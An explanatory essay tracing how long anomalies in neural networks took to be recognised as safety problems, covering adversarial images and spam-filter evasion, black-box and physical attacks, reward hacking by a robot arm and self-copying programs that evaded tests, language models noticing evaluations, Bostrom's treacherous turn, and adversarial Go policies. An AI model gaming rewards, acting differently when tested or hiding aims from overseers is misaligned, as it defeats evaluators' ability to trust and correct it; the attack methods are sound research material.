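# How long it took for neural network anomalies to be recognized as safety problems

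## What counts as noticing an anomaly, and as recognizing a safety problem?

Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and they often behave in ways their makers did not expect. Researchers now discuss some of these anomalies as possible safety problems, including adversarial examples (inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong), polysemantic neurons (single units that respond to several unrelated things) and glitch tokens (text fragments that were rare in a language model's training data and that the model handles erratically). Often someone noticed the anomaly well before anyone argued that it was dangerous, and this delay is the recognition lag. The lag is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as noticing and because "dangerous" has several meanings.

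### Why trained networks surprise their makers

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the constant, and f might, for example, turn every negative sum into zero. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer.

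The weights, also called parameters, start out random. During training, a procedure feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands or billions of examples. A language model is a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment, or token. Developers then usually train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it works as an assistant.

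An anomaly is a behaviour or internal structure that a neural network's builders did not expect and could not at first explain. Most anomalies arise because nobody chooses the network's weights by hand. Developers choose the data, the arrangement of the layers and the measure of error, and training produces weights that score well on that measure, though not necessarily in the way the developers had in mind. Blay Whitby, in a 2012 beginner's guide excerpted in the online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, wrote that the great advantage of neural networks is that they find their own criteria, and the great problem is that these may not be the ones you want. Reading the weights seldom reveals which criteria a network has found, so a mismatch tends to come out only when someone tries an unusual input or looks inside the network with special tools.

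### Three meanings of "safety problem"

Under the security framing, the worry is that an attacker could exploit the anomaly. For example, an image classifier may handle ordinary photographs well but fail on a picture that someone has altered to fool it, which matters if the classifier decides who may enter a building.

Under the reliability framing, an error is a safety problem if it could do harm, even without an attacker. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, has described a network that his group trained to sort photographs of insects into 54 classes. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, an image that marks which pixels drive the answer, showed that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. This error was merely embarrassing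 with insects, but a network that read X-rays the same way could hurt patients without anyone intending it.

Under the alignment framing, the anomaly could make an AI system pursue aims its makers did not intend, or hide that it is doing so. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm using rewards from a second network, which they had trained to predict human judgements of the arm's performance. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its goal, where it only looked as if it had reached the goal. More training on the same reward would not have helped, because the arm was already being rewarded for stopping there.

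Different people can make each of the three claims about the same anomaly in different years. A date of recognition therefore means little unless we also state which framing was recognized and who recognized it.

### Which events have dates

Somebody first sees the odd behaviour, often in private, and somebody later publishes it. At some point it gets a name, which makes it much easier to search for and argue about. Someone may then present the known anomaly as a safety problem, a step called reframing. This may be followed by uptake, which can take the form of follow-up papers, benchmarks, fixes, release checks or rules.

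These events need not happen in that order, and decades can separate them. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) retells a case from outside neural networks. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying evolution with small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying themselves any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs that stopped copying themselves when given those inputs had escaped deletion. After Ofria randomized the inputs, the surviving programs did the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along whole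 lineages.

Ofria ran into this during research published in 2001. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until misbehaving is safe for it. Ofria's account of what he saw came out in 2018, in a collection of such anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues. Muehlhauser applied Bostrom's phrase to Ofria's programs in 2021, twenty years after the research was published.

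For any one anomaly, the lag of a community C with respect to a framing F is

L(F, C) = (date at which C first states F) − (date of the first traceable observation).

An anomaly has a separate lag for each combination of framing and community. Computer security researchers may quickly recognize it as a security problem, while alignment researchers may take a long time to recognize it as an alignment problem.

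### Why the observation must be traceable

The most famous anomaly in neural network folklore may never have occurred. In the usual telling, the US Army had a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It got every picture right, including pictures that the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance on a fresh set. Someone eventually noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the ones without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

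*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, gathers dozens of versions of the story that differ on almost every detail. The event is set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the camera is on the ground, in the air or in orbit. One man recalled that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons. No version cites an original report. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman ruled out one candidate for the original study because the story was already in print in 1992, in an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that introduces it as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year, in nearly the same words, without calling it a legend.

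The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk some fifty years earlier about a network trained to detect tanks, and suggesting there that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may well have been about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford, whose method first reduced the photographs to edges, which removed overall brightness. If so, the network could hardly have made that mistake.

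Anyone who accepted the tank story as a first observation could date that observation anywhere across three decades, depending on which version they read. The story has also entered records that a historian might consult. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and *Report 422* under that incident is the essay that debunks the story. Accounts of real experiments also change in retelling. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would catch the fault. A year later an article on data science presented it as a network that had gone wrong by itself.

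An observation is traceable if a dated document describes it in enough detail for others to check, and if that document was written by someone who saw the behaviour or draws directly on their account. This rule excludes real sightings that nobody wrote down, which moves start dates later and makes lags look shorter. It also doesn't correct for selection bias, since oddities that nobody ever called dangerous seldom enter such a comparison.

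### A worked example: language models that remark on being tested

The lag is zero when the people who report an anomaly explain its danger in the same paper. It is negative when a community described the danger before anyone had seen the behaviour. Language models that comment on their own tests are an example of a negative lag, because the behaviour was published as soon as it was seen, or almost as soon, but the warning is much older.

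In March 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a language model named Claude 3 Opus. Testers had given it a "needle in a haystack" task, in which they hide one sentence in a mass of unrelated text and then ask about it. The hidden sentence named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best pizza topping. The model quoted the sentence and suggested that it had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", since the other documents were about programming, startups and finding work you love. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) printed the reply in full and noted that the contrived nature of the task might become a limitation as models improved. This concern about the quality of a test is close to the reliability framing, but it involves no claim that anyone could get hurt. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reported that Alex Albert,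 a prompt engineer at the company, also described the episode on social media on the day of the release.

A year later, *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*, published by Apollo Research on 17 March 2025, applied the alignment framing and added measurements. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended aims), placed a newer Anthropic model in staged situations where it could look through files and would find, for instance, that its developers' aims differed from the goal in its instructions. Another model then searched the reasoning Claude wrote before acting for any mention of a test. In one version of an exercise on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), up to 33% of runs contained such a mention. The researchers treated this as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without writing so. For the same reason,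 although models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned a test in at most 1% of cases, this is weak evidence that they failed to recognize one.

They called the tendency evaluation awareness and argued that a model that thinks its honesty is being tested may act more honestly than it otherwise would. In the worst case, a misaligned model could fake good behaviour to win trust, though they thought current models were unlikely to be doing this. They also described the note as less rigorous than a published paper, and their second measure, in which models guessed the purpose of a transcript, gave different results after small changes in formatting. These limitations don't change the date of recognition, because the argument was public, specific and addressed to other evaluators.

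Suppose that the clock stops there, in March 2025. It can start at three defensible points.

| Where the clock starts | Date | Time until March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofria's self-copying programs | 2001, when the research appeared | about 24 years |
| Bostrom's written warning | by July 2014 | more than 10 years |
| Claude 3 Opus's reply | March 2024 | about 12 months |

Bostrom warned about the plan to keep a powerful AI in a sandbox, a closed environment, and release it only if it behaved well there. An unfriendly AI would have as much reason to behave well in the sandbox as a friendly one, because good behaviour would get either of them released. His book was in circulation by July 2014, when the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) published a post on this argument.

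Bostrom's 2014 warning was an early statement of the alignment framing, so it sets the date of recognition. It does not count as noticing an anomaly, because he was reasoning about a hypothetical machine and had observed nothing. The lag for alignment researchers is then 2014 minus March 2024, or about minus nine and a half years.

If a warning about superintelligence is too general to count, there is a narrower one in *Taken out of context*, by Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023). Six months before Claude 3, they wrote that a language model able to recognize a test could score well on safety checks and act harmfully after release. They credited 2022 work by Richard Ngo and colleagues and by Ajeya Cotra. They judged that the base models of the day had at best a weak form of this ability, and tested for one of its components instead. They trained models on statements about invented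 chatbots, such as that one called Pangolin answers in German, without giving examples of it doing so. When a later prompt merely implied that the model was Pangolin, it could reply in German, provided that the training data had stated each fact in many different wordings. The experiment was meant to show that a model might likewise learn facts about a safety test from papers in its training data and use them when given the test. Counted from this paper, the lag is about minus six months.

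The rows of the table also describe slightly different things. Ofria's programs changed their behaviour under test without commenting on it. Claude 3 Opus commented on the test and answered the question anyway. The AI in Bostrom's argument would change its behaviour and keep quiet about it. Ofria's programs are the weakest starting point, because they were not neural networks and the story was not published until 2018. Later researchers have mostly started from Claude's pizza reply. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for the ability to tell tests from ordinary use, describes it as the first sighting.

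March 2024 is the best start date for language models, and it gives two different lags. Alignment researchers had foreseen the problem, so the lag to their warning is negative. It then took twelve months for someone to connect the warning to a behaviour that real models were showing. Twelve months is an upper limit, because Rudolf Laine and colleagues had already built a dataset in 2024 that tested, among other things, whether models could tell evaluation from deployment. If their work counts as the reframing, the delay was under ten months.

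Researchers took up the subject quickly after that. Needham and colleagues, whom *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits with the term, measured the ability in 2025, and Apollo Research studied it with OpenAI in September of that year. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity and found that it could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew with model size along a power law. A probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the model's behavior depends on it.

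By October 2025 the subject had reached the business press. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators at Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had all found that the model recognized tests much better than its predecessors did. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, they also found that it seemed to behave better as a result.

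In 2026 the concern began to change how evaluators work. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute collected records of its staff's everyday use of a coding assistant to compare with test scenarios. Its researchers concluded that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform outside a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Some developers now check for the problem themselves. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer compared how often the model mentioned a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary traffic. The rates were similar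 except on an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The developer added that a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognize one.

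## When did adversarial images become a security problem?

Two groups of researchers discovered adversarial examples independently. Computer security researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004, and they treated each success as a security problem because they were looking for ways past the filter. Deep-learning researchers found the effect in 2013 while studying what their image classifiers had learned, and took one to two years to argue that an attacker could use it.

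### How to make an adversarial image

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, a list of how fast the loss, a measure of the network's error, would change as each weight changed. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, calculate how the loss would change if each pixel of an image became slightly brighter or darker, and shift every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

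The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google, introduced this method in *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), along with an explanation of why such small changes work. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has 1,000 inputs, its weights have an average size of 0.1, and ε is 0.01, then moving each input in the direction of its weight's sign adds an average of only 0.001 per input. These additions all have the same sign, so the sum shifts by 1,000 ×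 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0, which can be enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.03. Images have many thousands of inputs, and with 10,000 the deliberate shift would be 10, although no single input would have moved any further.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. In the paper's best-known example, adding a pattern too faint for people to see made the network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

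They tested the explanation on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can see changes of that size but can still read the digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds only to inputs close to stored points, still misclassified 55.4%, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its wrong answers. Combining twelve networks hardly helped, since the group misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits, and 87.9% when the researchers designed the changes to fool only one of the twelve.

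Different networks also tended to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An attacker could therefore build adversarial images against their own network and hope they would also fool someone else's.

### Security researchers and spam filters, 2004 to 2013

Early spam filters gave each word a weight and added up the weights in a message. Spammers responded by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary email. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who took part in later research on such attacks, trace the field's beginnings to 2004 in their history, *Wild Patterns* (2017). That year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a linear filter without making the message much harder to read. They also proposed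 a filter that prepared for the attack by retraining on simulated attacks.

In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how much effort it took to get spam past a filter. A spammer who got no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer. One who could send test messages and see which arrived needed about 30. The spammer's approach resembles the linear argument about images, but a word can't be partly added, so spammers made large changes to the few words with the largest weights, whereas the gradient sign method makes a tiny change to every pixel.

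In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure. They sorted attacks by the attacker's goal and by whether the attacker could tamper with the training data (now called poisoning) or only with the inputs to a finished model (now called evasion). Adversarial images are a form of evasion.

In 2012 Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov demonstrated poisoning on support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with the widest possible gap. They used gradients to find the single extra training example that would do the most damage. On pairs of MNIST digits, one such example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

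At that time some security researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. Nedim Šrndić and Laskov built one to detect malicious PDF files, and reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They could not rigorously explain this but suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli later pointed out that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about attacks designed for nonlinear ones.

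Biggio and colleagues published such an attack in September 2013. They followed the gradient to find the change, within a limit on its total size, that would make the classifier most confident that a malicious file was harmless. The file had to keep working, so they could only add material to it. The attack defeated nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks, and it also worked on MNIST digits. It did not require access to the target classifier, because files designed to fool a substitute trained on similar data usually fooled the target too. Šrndić and Laskov then used the attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

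### Deep-learning researchers and an interpretation study, December 2013

Three months later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to understand what the networks had learned, not to attack them, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected a different background or a change in the object's shape, but the changes were almost invisible. The paper also reported a property of individual neurons, which belongs to the history of polysemantic neurons.

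Their method needed many more steps than the fast gradient sign method, which came a year later. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l. Since an exact solution was out of reach, they minimized

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term penalizes large changes and the second penalizes any answer other than l. They tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still worked.

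*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* describes small changes to images that caused errors in every network and with every image tested. In one figure, a network trained on photographs labels a varied set of slightly altered pictures as ostriches. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two of the results on digits in his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). Deliberate changes averaging 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to zero, while random noise averaging 0.1 left it at 51%.

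Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a different half of the data, so it was hard to blame the quirks of a single network. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images fill tiny pockets throughout the space of possible images, so that one is always close by but a test set almost never contains one. They also proposed adding them to the training data to make networks more accurate. They described no attacker or security scenario, and used the word "adversarial" to describe how they had chosen the images.

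Readers at first reacted with surprise more than alarm. In May 2014 mikejuk, a contributor to the technology forum Slashdot, called one of the findings "frankly astonishing" in *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*. In October the blogger Patrick Durusau reposted the abstract with a hint of an attacker in the title, *Intriguing properties of neural networks [Gaming Neural Networks]* (2014).

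Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon in November 2014. According to his notes, the group discussed whether the effect was a general feature of high-dimensional spaces and whether it showed something about how human perception differs from a network's, but did not discuss attackers. Shalizi also asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers, and wrote that "someone should try this for a support vector machine". Biggio and colleagues had done this more than a year earlier. The remark comes from only one reading group, but it is evidence of how little the two research communities knew of each other's work.

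### From curiosity to threat, 2014 to 2016

*Explaining and Harnessing*, which appeared in December 2014, dealt mainly with what adversarial images revealed about neural networks. It concluded that a network could label its test data correctly without understanding the task, and suggested that the kinds of model that are easiest to train might be intrinsically flawed.

The same month, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune described fooling images, which look like static or abstract patterns to people but which a network confidently labels as, for example, a lion. Adrian Colyer's summary *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) quotes a passage, apparently theirs, warning that the use of deep networks in driverless cars and other safety-critical products "raises the possibility of costly exploits". This is an early case of deep-learning researchers treating an anomaly as a security problem, though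 fooling images differ from slightly altered photographs. The three researchers revised the paper before publishing it in 2015, so they may have added the warning a few months after the first version.

Some people doubted that the attacks were practical. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, a commentary on the data-science website KDnuggets, that adversarial uses were worth thinking about. But Szegedy and colleagues' method required access to the model, which a real attacker might not have.

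Later that year, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, also on KDnuggets, Goodfellow addressed the broader claim that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice. He agreed that they were very unlikely to occur naturally, which weakens the case for treating them as a reliability problem, but he gave two reasons to care about them. The first was that training on adversarial examples made networks better at classifying ordinary ones. The second was that they do occur in practice when there is a real adversary, such as a spammer.

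Nicolas Papernot and colleagues answered Lipton's objection. Papernot was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, where he worked with the security researcher Patrick McDaniel. In November 2015 their team published a threat model for deep networks, describing what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In February 2016, with Goodfellow as a co-author, they published an attack that needed neither the target's weights nor its training data.

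Papernot and his colleagues sent a small set of images to the target network and trained a substitute network on the labels that came back. They then made new images by changing the old ones in the directions that most affected the substitute's answers, had the target label these too, and retrained the substitute on the larger set. After several rounds, they built adversarial images against the substitute and tried them on the target. The target, a handwritten-digit network that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online, misclassified 84.24% of the images. Biggio and colleagues had used substitutes in 2013, but Papernot's team showed that an attacker could train one from the answers of a commercial service.

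Attackers could send the service exact pixel values, but someone who wanted to fool a camera could not. In July 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tested whether adversarial images would still work when photographed. They printed the images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a standard image classifier. When they made the images with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the classifier still got about two thirds of the photographs wrong. Images made with more careful methods, which make subtler changes, lost more of their effect when photographed.

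In October 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues presented a physical attack on face recognition at a major computer security conference. They printed eyeglass frames with patterns designed to suit ordinary printers and to keep working as the wearer moved. When one of the male researchers wore a pair, the system identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the video frames. The researchers knew the inner workings of the system they were attacking. The pattern was plainly visible, but only on the glasses, where people expect to see something.

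Several people helped recast adversarial images as a security problem. Papernot and McDaniel's group did the most to bring the vocabulary of computer security into deep learning, and Goodfellow was the main link between the two communities. He co-authored the 2013 paper that reported adversarial examples, the 2014 paper that explained them, and the papers on the MetaMind attack and the test with printed photographs. His talks also moved toward security. The reading list in the slides for Goodfellow (2016) starts with Szegedy's paper, and its section on attacks ends with work on malware. A year later, Goodfellow (2017) presented adversarial examples alongside spam, poisoned training data and model theft.

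In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Goodfellow (2018) recalled that most machine-learning research had assumed that training and test examples come independently from the same source. This may explain part of the delay. Under that assumption, an image that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to a network's expected error, however badly the network handles it. The assumption excludes attackers, who can choose such an image on purpose.

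### The start date and the length of the lag

Biggio and Roli complained that researchers in computer vision and computer security wrote as though the field had begun in 2014. To show that it was older, they listed a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a workshop on AI and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017. They also argued that deep-learning researchers had rediscovered older results, including substitute models and attacks that follow the gradient in repeated steps. Even in malware detection, where evasion was an established problem, some recent work presented adversarial examples as a new threat.

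Biggio and Roli had a stake in the argument, because much of the overlooked work was their own, but the publication dates support their main point. The 2013 discovery by Szegedy and colleagues was still new in an important respect, since it showed that changes too small to see could fool large networks trained on photographs. Biggio and Roli acknowledged that the two groups had made their discoveries in parallel and from different starting points.

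The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks also brought the subject far more attention. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on defences in about two years. In a May 2018 talk, *Is “adversarial examples” an Adversarial Example?*, the computer scientist David Evans projected from the year's count so far that about 1,240 papers on adversarial examples would appear that year.

These are the lags for the security framing:

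| Community and anomaly | First traceable observation | First security framing | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researchers, linear spam filters | 2004, Dalvi and colleagues | the same paper | zero |
| Security researchers, neural networks | September 2013, Biggio and colleagues | the same paper | zero, or about −7 years from Barreno's general warning |
| Deep-learning researchers, counting the warning about fooling images | December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues | December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues | about 12 months |
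| Deep-learning researchers, counting only slightly altered images | December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues | November 2015, Papernot and colleagues | about 23 months |

The spam filters in the first row were not neural networks, so they don't strictly count, but they gave security researchers a reason to expect the same weakness elsewhere. Spammers were evading filters before 2004 but didn't publish papers about it. The delay was 12 months if one sentence about a related anomaly counts as recognition, and 23 months if it doesn't. The longer figure fits the definition better, because Papernot's team discussed adversarial examples directly and described the attacker in detail.

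### Would a real attacker bother with invisible changes?

By 2018 most research on defences used the same test. Researchers took ordinary images from a test set, let an imaginary attacker change each pixel by at most ε, and counted how often the network still labelled the images correctly. In July 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, asked which real attackers would face these limits. They found no convincing case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from a particular original.

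A spam message must still sell something and a malicious program must still run, but neither has to stay close to an earlier version. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over or cover it. The car would have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow them down. An attacker who can choose the picture may not have to alter anything. If a network misreads 1% of ordinary photographs, the attacker can search for one of those. Some defences against tiny changes made networks less accurate on ordinary images, which would make that search easier.

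Gilmer and colleagues used Goodfellow's definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. This definition does not require the change to be small. Biggio and Roli had already traced the emphasis on small changes to the 2013 study, which used them to measure how unstable deep networks were. They thought a security test should instead assume that the attacker wants the network to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and should report how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. They still measured the attacker's freedom by distance from an original image, and Gilmer's group questioned whether that was the right measure.

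Sharif's glasses are a partial counterexample to the argument from Gilmer's group, because some attackers do have to avoid notice. A guard might stop someone in a mask but would probably ignore a pair of colourful glasses. The attacker can still look different, as long as they don't look suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues included this kind of attack among those they thought deserved more study.

Another reply is that the test is useful even if no attacker would follow its rules. In a 2019 guide to evaluating defences, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave reasons to study adversarial examples that don't depend on an attacker, such as measuring a network's worst-case behaviour and comparing its abilities with people's. These reasons justify the research on grounds other than security.

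Another argument for keeping the narrow test is that an attacker who can make any change can make a tiny one, so a network that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test proves much less, because a network that withstands every tiny change may still be fooled by a pair of printed glasses.

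## When did AI alignment researchers take up adversarial vulnerability?

Alignment researchers took up adversarial examples in June 2016, two and a half years after deep-learning researchers discovered them. Unlike security researchers, they worried about failures that need no attacker. An AI system, or the process that trains it, might find inputs that fool a network because fooling it earns a reward. Alignment researchers did not begin testing this in large experiments until 2022.

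### The cleaning robot and its reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from poor design. Olah announced the paper on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) and complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical.

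Amodei and colleagues used the running example of a robot that cleans offices. If it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it might close its eyes. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Designers who want to reward something abstract, such as tidiness, may have to train a neural network to score it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that adversarial examples might fool such a network, so the robot could end up arranging rooms that the network scores as tidy but people would not. They suggested adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, but warned that it would prevent only some kinds of reward hacking.

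They wrote little more about it. They did not mention adversarial examples in their discussion of inputs that differ from the training data, where a reader might expect them, and they listed security as a separate, related topic. Still, they framed the problem as one of alignment, since the robot would pursue an unintended aim with no attacker involved. If nobody did so earlier, the lag is 30 months, only seven months longer than deep-learning researchers took to describe an attacker in detail.

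### Why a good average is not enough

In February 2018 Paul Christiano argued that even rare serious failures would be intolerable in a powerful AI system, which could do irreversible damage before anyone stepped in. Such failures are hard to find by testing. A system that goes badly wrong on one input in a million will probably pass a test of ten thousand inputs, but it will fail about a thousand times if it answers a billion requests. Christiano thought the difficulty of guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case was among the likeliest reasons why researchers might fail to align systems built with current methods.

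Christiano worried less about ordinary mistakes than about failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. He saw three possible remedies: adversarial training, mathematical proof that no input triggers the behaviour, and tools for looking inside the network. To show the limits of adversarial training, he supposed that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. At that rate, a month of testing would find about 20 failures, and a thousand months of use would reveal about ten more. A commenter added that developers have to find every kind of failure in advance, because any one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

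In 2019 Evan Hubinger developed the argument in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. "Inner alignment" concerns the possibility that a model acquires an aim of its own during training, different from the one its developers reward. Hubinger started with a model that misbehaves at random. Let p be the chance that it behaves acceptably at any one step, and assume at first that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After m training steps without misbehaviour, the chance that it will behave well through n further steps is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance that it misbehaves at least once after release is therefore

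n / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 1% over ten thousand steps of use and about 50% over a million.

The formula assumes that inputs before and after release come from the same source, but a deceptive model would look for differences between them. Hubinger borrowed an example from Christiano about RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody had published. A model could behave well until someone published the factors and it came across them. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but testers can't produce them, so adversarial training would never expose the model.

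Christiano responded by proposing to relax the testers' task, and Hubinger worked out the idea in more detail. The testers would only have to describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer with tools for looking inside the model would estimate how the model would respond. The description must not itself specify that the model behaves badly, because no model could pass a test on "inputs that make it want to kill everyone". The scheme also needs an overseer that the model can't deceive, and Hubinger offered it as a research agenda, not a finished method.

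### A filter for injuries

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, ran an early experiment with ordinary adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model to propose continuations of a text and a classifier meant to reject any in which someone got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and the team wanted the classifier to miss as few injuries as possible, however the text described them.

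The researchers attacked the classifier in several ways and trained it on the examples that fooled it. People first wrote these examples by hand, then a program paraphrased the successful ones, and finally people rewrote texts with a software tool. The training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary text, and it roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new failure. One reader of the results had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and thought the first doubling was probably the easiest.

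In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing the alignment problem into two parts. People may be unable to tell whether an AI system's action was good, and a system that they can judge correctly may still fail catastrophically on rare occasions. The project's injury filter addressed the rare failures. The task was designed to be easy to judge, so the experiment could not show whether adversarial training would work against a model that was hiding something.

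### How amateurish play beat superhuman Go programs

Some researchers hoped that adversarial examples would disappear as AI systems became more capable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, so it had always trained against an opponent trying to win.

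The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. With 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

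Researchers had beaten the Go program KataGo by tricking it into passing too early. When they forbade it to do so, the trick failed in all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, that exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

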